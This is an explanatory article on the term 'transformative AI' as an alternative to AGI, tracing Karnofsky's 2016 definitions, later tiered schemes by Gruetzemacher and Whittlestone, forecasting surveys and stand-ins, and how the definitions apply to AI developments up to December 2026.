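# "Transformative AI" as an alternative to AGI in governance and forecasting

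## What is "transformative AI", and why did Open Philanthropy prefer it to AGI?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky proposed the term in May 2016 while he led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky wanted a name for the kind of AI that justified the attention. Researchers and forecasters have since used the term alongside, and sometimes instead of, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), an older term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

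A capability-based definition of advanced AI identifies a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it, while an impact-based definition identifies it by its actual or potential effects on society. Definitions of AGI are mostly capability-based. Writers usually present transformative AI as the impact-based alternative. Karnofsky's short definition fits that description, but the longer one in the same post combines effects with abilities.

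### The terms already in use

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared "transformative AI" with three existing terms, all of which measure machines against people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. Karnofsky used Wikipedia's definition of AGI at the time, which was the intelligence of a hypothetical machine that could perform "any intellectual task" a human can. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant an AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

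Müller and Bostrom coined the HLMI wording for a survey that 170 experts answered in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They found "human-level intelligence" elusive and likely to provoke resistance, and they thought familiar labels such as AGI would tie the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. One expert still replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most professions" meant most of the occupations that exist or the ones most working people hold.

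AGI has never had an agreed test. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that this did little harm while AI was far from meeting any definition, but current systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She points to claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people still put it a decade or more away.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues try to define AGI precisely, in terms of capabilities alone. They break general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and specify tasks that well-educated people can often do. They leave out physical skills and warn that their measure does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy, so a machine could pass every task and change very little.

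### A funder's question

Open Philanthropy needed a term that would help it choose causes. Karnofsky's companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists the organisation's three criteria for doing so: importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness and tractability. Open Philanthropy also practised "hits-based giving", accepting a high risk of failure for the sake of a few very large successes, so it had reason to consider extreme outcomes even when they were unlikely.

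In its work on US policy, the organisation had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought that some causes should be measured against something larger. He asked whether anything in a given cause could compare with the most significant developments in history, and expected that for most causes the answer would be no. His examples of such developments were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Both had permanently changed civilisation, and both seemed to him to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, that is, from applied human intelligence. AI that could do a wide range of jobs, or make major contributions to science, might cause a change of the same order.

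Karnofsky asked the same question, more informally, about other candidates, including far greater control over human biology, very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and global pandemics. He concluded that AI stood out over a twenty-year horizon. Unexpectedly fast progress in AI could also make several of the other developments happen sooner.

Karnofsky classifies AI systems by their importance, so a funder can set aside much of the usual argument about machine minds. A system can count as transformative without consciousness, emotions or many human abilities, provided it can do enough to bring about major changes in the world.

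### Two definitions in one post

Definition 1 says that transformative AI is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". It doesn't specify what abilities the AI must have. Karnofsky conceded that this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he added Definition 2, under which a system counts as transformative if it passes any one of three tests.

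| Test | What the AI must be able to do | What must happen in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology | People come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of Definition 1 |
| Jobs | Perform, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks behind most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or behind more than half of world wages | Nothing |
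| AI-centred technology | No particular ability; Karnofsky's examples are surveillance and autonomous weapons | The technology becomes the main driver of such a transition |

Karnofsky's jobs test is a capability test. A system would pass it once it could do the work at the right price, even if law, habit or caution kept every employer from using it. Some definitions of AGI work the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, describes the *Levels of AGI* framework that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Under that framework, a system needs only the potential to replace human labour, because legal, ethical and safety concerns can hold back deployment for reasons unrelated to the technology.

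Transformative AI and AGI are therefore less distinct than their names suggest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes Karnofsky's concept as based on "measurable macro-level impact rather than capability thresholds". This description fits Definition 1 but not the jobs test, which is a capability threshold with a cost condition.

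Karnofsky included the jobs test because he thought AI with such broad abilities would probably transform the economy, and would probably also far surpass people in some fields and so pass one of the other tests. His reasoning depends on a prediction about impact, so a reader who expects companies and governments to absorb such systems slowly could agree that a system had passed the jobs test and still deny that it was transformative.

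The science test requires both an ability and an outcome, and the outcome can only be judged later. The AI must be able to work "unaided by humans", but it need not actually do so. Karnofsky included this condition to distinguish the AI he had in mind from the research tools of 2016, and he thought scientists and AI together might well make faster progress than AI alone.

Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. An AI that could do most of the world's jobs but nobody deployed would meet Definition 2 and fail Definition 1. One of his own examples seems to meet Definition 1 but not Definition 2.

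### The case for a wider term

The example concerns AI that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, but can do little else. It cannot negotiate a contract, teach a class or run the experiments it has designed. It is neither AGI nor HLMI, and it is certainly not a superintelligence. Yet if a shortage of ideas and experimental designs is holding research back, laboratories using this AI might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, and the resulting inventions would reach people who had never dealt with an AI system. Definition 1 covers this case because it defines transformative AI by its effect. Definition 2, read strictly, may not, since its science test calls for AI that could do all of the scientists' work, and people would still be doing part of it.

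Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be mostly less restrictive than the other three terms, with room for cases like this one. Nearly anything that counted as AGI, HLMI or superintelligence would also pass the jobs test. In a footnote to the post on Open Philanthropy's site, he named one exception, a system that cost more to run than human workers cost to employ, which he thought minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly. Müller and Bostrom noticed that their wording for HLMI leaves a further gap, since a machine could master most occupations but not the few that employ most of the world's workers. The jobs test avoids this by counting jobs and wages.

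One reason Karnofsky gave for including narrower systems in the term was that their benefits and risks might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. The companion post gives the example of AI that only speeds up the development of a powerful technology. This could put the technology in the hands of authoritarians or terrorists, so misuse is a danger even when a system's abilities are narrow. Karnofsky thought a globally catastrophic accident, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal and nobody can check it, made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI. A funder who prepared only for superintelligence might plan for such an accident and neglect misuse. The drawback of the broad term is that readers can't tell from it which of these dangers is at issue.

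His other reason was timing. Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years relied on there being many possible paths to it, not all of which require replicating most of what human brains do. An event that can happen in several ways is at least as likely as any one of them, so an estimate for HLMI can serve as a rough floor for transformative AI. But broadening the term also raises the forecast without any new fact about AI. This is fine for a funder who cares about the whole range of outcomes, but it can mislead a reader who pictures a humanlike machine. In 2021, Karnofsky was still trying to shed the "baggage" of the AGI debate in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, arguing that something narrower would be enough to be transformative.

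Some later writers define transformative AI more narrowly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes Karnofsky but defines transformative AI as a suite of algorithms with which unaided machines could do every economically valuable task better than people. Transformative AI in this sense "largely coincides" with AGI, though it sets a somewhat higher bar. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the same definition. Karnofsky's jobs test set the threshold at half of the world's wages, and his other tests did not require any share of wages. The newer definition also excludes the narrow scientific AI that helped to motivate the term.

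Even Open Philanthropy, which introduced the term, has blurred its meaning. In a 2024 collection of its staff's writings on AI, it described transformative AI as systems able to equal or exceed human intelligence and to "dramatically alter the course of human civilization". This definition reintroduces the comparison with human minds that Karnofsky had set out to make unnecessary.

### How large a change?

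Other readers made the opposite mistake and took the term to mean something too small. On 1 June 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published a short clarification, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*. He wrote that, in the organisation's experience, most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was partly to blame, since people who use that phrase about AI and other new technologies typically mean a much smaller change. Muehlhauser offered no survey to support this impression, but the confusion is plausible because the two phrases sound so alike.

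To show the scale he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history. He had assembled them for a longer personal report, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which runs from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE:

- **Life expectancy at birth.** The global average may have moved by about five years before industrialisation. Its highest point by 2000 was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.
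- **Output per person.** On the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, in 1990 international dollars, this stayed between roughly 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800. It reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000.
- **Extreme poverty.** Nearly everyone lived in it for nearly all of history.
- **Energy capture.** This covers food, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day.
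- **War-making capacity.** Muehlhauser used it as a stand-in for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can fly people and goods just as far.
- **Democracy.** The measure is the share of people living in one.

The Black Death, the two world wars and the later "second" and "third" industrial revolutions were all much smaller changes than the rise that followed the industrial revolution. In his report, Muehlhauser also wrote that a universal cure for cancer would be hugely beneficial, but he expected its impact to be vastly smaller than that of AI able to automate most human labour.

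Muehlhauser found no usable long-run figures for happiness or social ties, and the historian Ian Morris's series for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. Muehlhauser also assumed that the industrial revolution caused the upturn, while admitting that this was "quite plausibly wrong". The cause matters less here than it would in a history of the period, because the chart is meant to show how large the change was.

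But that magnitude makes Karnofsky's scientific example questionable. He had allowed for AI that speeds up science about as much as the Scientific Revolution did, yet Muehlhauser lists the Scientific Revolution among the events that fall far short of the Industrial Revolution. AI that only matched the Scientific Revolution might qualify only through its later effects.

In a footnote on such delays, Muehlhauser wrote that he did not necessarily expect the full effects of AI to show within the next few decades. He thought there was a decent chance that developments in AI would by then have more or less "locked in" those effects, just as the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. Going by DeLong's figures, someone measuring output per person in 1810 would have noticed little unusual. To apply the impact-based definition in time, people would therefore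 have to judge that a transition had become inevitable before the statistics showed it. Muehlhauser's chart gives a sense of scale for that judgement but no cut-off. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, responded to the remaining ambiguity by dividing the term into levels.

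## What did Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add?

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, kept Karnofsky's idea of defining advanced AI by its effects and added levels of transformation. The 2019 version of their paper has two levels. The version in *Futures* has three, which correspond roughly to what nuclear weapons did to warfare, what electricity did to daily life and what the industrial revolution did to civilisation.

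### Vague terms, old and new

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone share Karnofsky's view that "human-level AI" and AGI are poor terms for discussing society's future, since they are ill-defined and direct attention to humanlike or very general systems. They cite Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, as someone who avoided this. In 1965 Simon expected machines that could substitute for people in any function of an organisation, but he discussed them in purely economic terms.

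Their complaint about AGI still holds. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had said AGI was here. Two months later, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the writer Ethan Mollick had called a newer model from Anthropic "almost" AGI.

The word "transformative" was ambiguous too. By 2018 the White House was saying that AI "is quickly transforming American life and American business", and consultants were using the same verb for changes in banking, but Karnofsky meant something far larger. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone worried that people who forecast or plan for AI would misunderstand one another, and they found that even researchers' definitions left much unspecified. They compared Karnofsky's definition with three others, from a research agenda on AI governance by Allan Dafoe, an article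 on AI and the balance of power by Michael Horowitz, and a survey of American attitudes by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe.

| Definition | What counts as transformative AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | What makes a transition comparable |
| Dafoe, 2018 | AI that could radically change people's welfare, wealth or power | How large a radical change is |
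| Horowitz, 2018 | AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence | What lies between those two points |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2019 | Advanced AI whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution | What makes an impact that profound |

Horowitz's definition covers a range of capability with an upper limit, so it would exclude a superintelligence that remade the world. Of the other three definitions, only Karnofsky's short one requires the transition to happen. The other two use "could" and "may", so a system can qualify before it has changed anything.

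### From two levels to three

In the 2019 version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separated transformative AI from "radically transformative AI" (RTAI), the level that matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. At both levels, a change counted as transformative if society could not easily undo it. They described changes along three dimensions: generality (how much of life they touch), fundamentality (how deep they go) and extremity (how large they are).

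They also asked whether the lower level would come first. Gruetzemacher put that question to an audience at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in London in 2019. The 2019 version of the paper named four ways RTAI might arrive: a radical, rapid, accelerated or incremental shift. Governments would have time to learn from a long period of change on the scale of electricity, but not from a sudden jump.

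The historical evidence is inconclusive. Steam power eventually transformed nearly everything, but nuclear weapons changed warfare without directly leading to any broader transformation. The *Futures* version treats the order of events as an open question and recommends preparing for several scenarios.

That version also replaced the three dimensions with two, breadth and extremity, and added a lower level for AI that transforms a single domain. It based every level on a technology's potential impact, because no one can be certain in advance how a given system will affect society. It also made "practically irreversible" change central to the scheme.

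Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take their account of irreversibility from the economist Aviel Verbruggen. An irreversible change lasts a long time, cannot be undone except perhaps at enormous cost, and creates, removes or damages something that has no working substitute. Since nobody can prove that a change will last forever, they count a change as irreversible in practice if, once it exists, no group could reverse it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because hospitals and trade depend on it, and removing it would probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons also qualify, because they permanently altered the calculations behind any conflict between great powers.

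Lock-in is the related idea that a widely used technology becomes very hard to abandon, whether or not it was a good choice. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which typists still use although better layouts exist. The example also shows why the scheme needs breadth and extremity as well as irreversibility, since a permanent change can be trivial.

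| Level | Potential effect | Historical analogue | AI that might reach it, in the authors' view | Karnofsky's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain or sector | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | AI-driven surveillance; lethal autonomous weapons | None |
| Transformative AI, in their lower sense | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Decision-making systems that learn from stored data; language models that let people talk to machines | None |
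| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, plus radical change in measures of human progress and wellbeing, or the reversal of trends that people had thought practically irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks, or automate substantial parts of science | Transformative AI |

The middle level uses economists' idea of a general purpose technology, which starts with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses and spillover effects. Economic historians count steam power, railways, electricity, mass production and computers as examples. They usually leave out nuclear weapons, which is why Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a separate level for deep change in a narrow field. For the top level, they follow scholars who set the agricultural and industrial revolutions apart from everything since. The economic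 historian Joel Mokyr calls the industrial revolution a "phase transition", after which the economy no longer behaved according to its old parameters.

The scheme is clearer than the definitions it replaced, but some of its boundaries are still vague. The lowest level has no minimum size, so read literally it could include an AI equivalent of the QWERTY keyboard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone evidently have more important domains in mind, since they mention warfare and education. They also concentrate on cases in which breadth and extremity rise together. Autonomous weapons might be an exception because they could start a war between great powers, and they concede that a weapon or surveillance system could have much wider effects than its place on the lowest level suggests. They leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems because they consider such harms reversible to a significant degree.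 People who think automated systems can entrench discrimination would be less ready to accept this.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that the top level of their scale is harder to illustrate, because each lower level has a single technology as its analogue but RTAI has only whole periods of history. They think steam power and the domestication of plants at least set off the industrial and agricultural revolutions, but historians do not agree that any single technology caused a change of that size on its own. Clusters of technologies, together with other social factors, seem to have caused these changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is arguably less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. This is reasonable, but it makes the label hard to apply to any particular system.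 If a dozen AI technologies together brought about a new industrial revolution, it isn't obvious which of them, if any, was the radically transformative one.

### One name for two sizes of change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone meant to remove an ambiguity, but they gave "transformative AI" a second technical meaning. They used the term for their middle level, while Karnofsky was already using it for what they call RTAI, their top level. Their transformative AI only has to bring about as large a change as electricity did, which Open Philanthropy had explicitly said was too small.

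Later authors have cited both meanings without separating them. In a 2024 post explaining why it would build its scenarios around transformative AI, the research group Convergence Analysis quoted Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition of the middle level, then introduced the next definitions with the word "similarly". One of these, from the research organisation Epoch AI, requires a change comparable to the industrial revolution, which would exclude electricity even though it meets Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition.

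Convergence Analysis then defined transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". This is close to the electricity level, but Convergence Analysis names the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its loose benchmarks. The word "causes" also makes the definition depend on actual rather than potential impact, although Convergence Analysis insists in the same post that transformative AI may be developed on one date and transform society on another. The post also mentions tidier terms from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, which separate the two sizes of change without using the word "transformative". He calls steam engines and domesticated crops "revolutionary technologies", a special class within general purpose technologies.

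López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, cite both versions of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper and recommend the term "transformative AI" for the same reason, that a system need not have every human ability to matter. They do not adopt the paper's levels, and their precedents, the steam engine and the internet, belong to different levels if steam represents the industrial revolution. They add that transformative AI differs from such earlier breakthroughs in its potential to be a general purpose technology, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone already list steam power and the internet as general purpose technologies.

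The term "radically transformative AI" (RTAI) has been used mainly in Gruetzemacher's own later work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams playing governments and technology companies race to build RTAI. One of the facilitators' main messages for policymakers is that AI can destabilise societies well before anyone builds RTAI, which is hard to say concisely with only one level of transformative AI.

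But in the game, RTAI is once again a capability. Players reach it by advancing through a four-step technology tree, where the top step is either an AGI that pursues goals as an agent or a broad collection of separate AI services. A team can therefore have RTAI in its laboratory before society has changed. It would be hard to write the rules any other way because players need something to build, and real governments and companies are in much the same position.

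Few writers elsewhere seem to have adopted these distinctions. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, lists RTAI among terms based on social impact but omits the narrow level, and warns that many such terms are little known outside academic debate. The *Transformative AI* entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki for AI safety researchers uses Karnofsky's definition. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay on AI policy, starts from the possibility of a transition at least as significant as the industrial revolution and calls the systems behind it simply "transformative". These examples don't measure overall usage, but they suggest that people who mean change on the scale of the industrial revolution mostly still say "transformative AI".

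### The levels and AI in December 2026

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI could reach the lowest level through wider use of the capabilities that existed when they wrote, without further technical advances. Surveillance could permanently shift power towards the state, and swarms of armed drones could change conflict in something like the way nuclear weapons did. Because the definition requires only potential, some AI had arguably met it by 2022. Karnofsky's test for AI-centred technology covers the same two examples but is much stricter, and neither has yet driven a transition on the scale it requires.

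Mathematics is a newer candidate for narrow transformation. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result is stronger than the one OpenAI released in September.

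This may make mathematics a transformed "domain or sector of society", depending on how one reads the phrase. The irreversible change would have to be in how mathematicians work, because the permanence of a proof is not enough. Solving two famous problems in three months makes such a change likely, and the definition requires only the potential for it.

Karnofsky's science test, which requires both unaided ability and an industrial-scale outcome, is further from being met. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account, in which the mathematician guided the search from a simpler setting to a harder one and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This collaboration doesn't show whether Claude could have managed alone. A proof about prime numbers is also not yet a technology, and no AI-developed technology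 has had the required effect on the world. The episode fits better with Karnofsky's looser example of AI that speeds up research alongside people.

The jobs test needs evidence from ordinary work, and Epoch AI has tried to collect some by giving models tasks its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its reviewers grade the results by the standard they apply to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

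These results are evidence against the claim that AI has passed the jobs test, but they are not conclusive. Epoch is a specialised research organisation, and a model that falls short there might still do a great deal of routine office work. But Karnofsky's test covers the world's full-time jobs in 2016, many of them on farms, in shops and on building sites, where skill at desk work matters little. The alternative threshold of half of world wages is probably easier to reach, since desk jobs tend to pay more. Employment figures would not settle the question, because employers can lay off staff in anticipation of AI that can't yet do the work, or keep people on after it can.

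Gruetzemacher, who helped define the middle level, wrote with colleagues in 2024 that the early effects of generative AI could already count as change on that level, which is the scale of electricity. The original paper had proposed language models as one of two routes, so its forecast looks good. It is less clear whether the effects are broad enough. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe AI's impact as "nowhere near evenly distributed across the economy" and expect the unevenness to grow. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

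Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest a pervasive rise in economic productivity as the indicator for this level, but give no figure. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. This is weak evidence against the claim that AI has reached the middle level, because general purpose technologies usually raise productivity late, after businesses have reorganised around them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adapted their definition to allow for this delay. Weak productivity growth therefore could not rule out the claim for years, though a boom could confirm it.

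The definition of RTAI is the hardest to apply. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected RTAI to come from systems able to do most economically relevant tasks, which Epoch's results suggest do not exist yet, or from the automation of substantial parts of science, which is a fair description of where mathematics is heading. But their definition requires only *potential* impacts extreme enough to change the trend in long-run measures of human wellbeing, and they do not say what a technology's potential includes. If it means the impact Claude Fable 5.2 could have once every organisation had adopted it, nobody knows whether the model qualifies. If it also includes the models that developers will build from the same methods, the language models of 2020 may already have qualified.

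## Can anyone forecast transformative AI, or is the term too vague?

Forecasters can't put a date on transformative AI until they decide what would count as its arrival. Most have replaced Karnofsky's definition with a measurable stand-in, such as a growth rate or a share of human work. People can forecast these stand-ins, but the stand-ins describe different events, and the forecast dates are decades apart.

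### Growth, work and science

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined TAI in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so the threshold is about 30%. At that rate, the economy would double in about 2.6 years instead of about 23.

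Economists and forecasters often call growth of 30% a year "explosive". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, applies the word to any year when real world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in all earlier years. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a quick recovery after a disaster doesn't count. The review warns against high confidence that AI would cause such growth, partly because the prediction extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

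Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable. Epoch AI's version, quoted in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, has a similar condition, "if deployed widely". These conditions let a forecaster set aside regulation and slow adoption. They also make the definitions hard to check, because statistical agencies measure actual growth rather than what full adoption would bring.

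In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) instead defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. This is a lower bar than Karnofsky's short definition. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences and collected 406 email addresses. They received 164 complete responses.

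Their questionnaire was about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people were then paid to do, and never mentioned transformative AI or AGI. Respondents estimated when AI could do a given share of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. Some questions allowed any collection of specialised systems, and others required a single "broadly capable" one. The table gives the median answers, in years from 2018.

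| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks, any collection of systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, any collection of systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, any collection of systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do half of all paid tasks by 2028, and the same chance that it could do 99% of them by 2068. Both thresholds fall within the survey's definition of transformative AI, though the forecast dates are forty years apart.

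The questions also did not match the definition, because respondents estimated when automation would be feasible, not when it would replace anyone, and the wording set no limit on cost. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later criticised the definition themselves, writing that it gave only a lower bound and that it was unclear what counted as economically useful work.

Karnofsky's own stand-in, from 2021, was PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI, in one system or many, that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It resembles the science test in Karnofsky's 2016 post but doesn't require any resulting technology to transform the world, so a forecaster has to predict only what the AI can do. Karnofsky argued separately that enough automation would make science advance faster than ever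 before, because research results would feed back into more research.

### What the forecasters predicted

In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In *Where AI forecasting stands today* (2021), he put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His 2036 estimate had barely changed, although he now described transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", with PASTA as the main example.

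He knew of no graph showing "transformativeness" rising towards a threshold, so he looked for underlying trends that might predict it. He compared this to a pan of water that shows no bubbles at 150°F but will boil if the temperature keeps rising to 212°F. He found Cotra's forecast the most informative. It used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to work out how much it might take to train a comparable AI model, then projected when a developer could afford that much. Cotra's median was about 2050, and a 2022 update moved it to about 2040. The method mainly predicts when AI will have humanlike abilities, and it is a further assumption that such AI would speed up growth tenfold.

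A much simpler estimate used only how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* reports the resulting probability as 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on questions including the chance of AGI by 2043. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated 0.4%. The contest rules described AGI as AI that could cheaply learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already in large-scale use by 2043. By that standard, self-driving vehicles that made every human driver unnecessary would not qualify, and they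 used the term "transformative AGI" to emphasize how demanding it was.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. It gives a 60% chance that developers find the right algorithms and a 40% chance that AI can then learn faster than people do, for a combined 24%. Adding the condition that AI can match a human worker for less than $25 an hour lowers the total to 3.8%. The need for cheap, capable robots and enough chips and electricity reduces it to about 1%. After accounting for possible derailment by regulation, AI-related caution, war, pandemics or depression, the estimated chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is 0.4%.

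Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any product of ten probabilities will be small. But much of their pessimism also comes from the requirements for cost and robots. On the same estimates, the probability of getting the software alone, at any price, is 24%, which is well within the judges' range. They point out that cost and robots would be irrelevant if the danger were a single act, such as designing a devastating weapon, but they assumed that the judges were worried about AI doing large amounts of ordinary work.

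Forecasts can depend on wording even when the event is the same. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about HLMI, which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the medians as 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, and attributes the later date partly to economic deployment. That explanation doesn't fit the survey's wording. Since the first round in 2016, the automation question has been about whether machines *could* do each occupation better and more cheaply, not whether anyone would employ them.

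The occupations question should have much the same answer as the tasks question, since occupations consist of tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted the same problem in the 2016 results, where the medians were 45 years away for tasks and 120 for occupations. Karnofsky concluded that the surveyed researchers weren't thinking very hard. They may also have pictured different things, perhaps a list of chores when asked about tasks and the last surgeon or judge when asked about occupations. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a difference of 69 years, while the HLMI median moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

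Public arguments about timelines have a similar weakness. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, contrasts two well-known forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. They surely disagree about the pace of progress, but full automation of remote work is also harder to achieve, because a country of geniuses could exist for years before it took over every remote job.

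### Could anyone settle a forecast?

When Karnofsky published his 2021 forecasts, one reader objected that nobody could ever say whether they had come true. Many developments might count as a "qualitatively different future", and the reader thought the comparison with the industrial revolution hardly helped. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, but it grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Computers were essential to the later growth, so by this reasoning existing software had perhaps already caused a transition on the required scale.

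The arithmetic is correct, since almost tripling in eighty years means growth of about 1.4% a year and a thirtyfold increase means about 4.3%. Population growth explains only part of the difference. Magnus Vinding notes in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* that world output in 2020 was more than ten times its 1950 level, while the population had roughly tripled, so output per person also more than tripled.

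Muehlhauser had already given much of the answer with his chart of the industrial revolution, which shows a clear break from the preceding centuries, when living standards hardly moved. If "comparable to the industrial revolution" means a comparable break in the trend, the growth since 1940 doesn't qualify, because it continued a rise that had already begun. Growth also didn't speed up as computers spread. It was around 6% a year in the mid-1960s and, according to Vinding, averaged 2.65% from 2015 to 2022.

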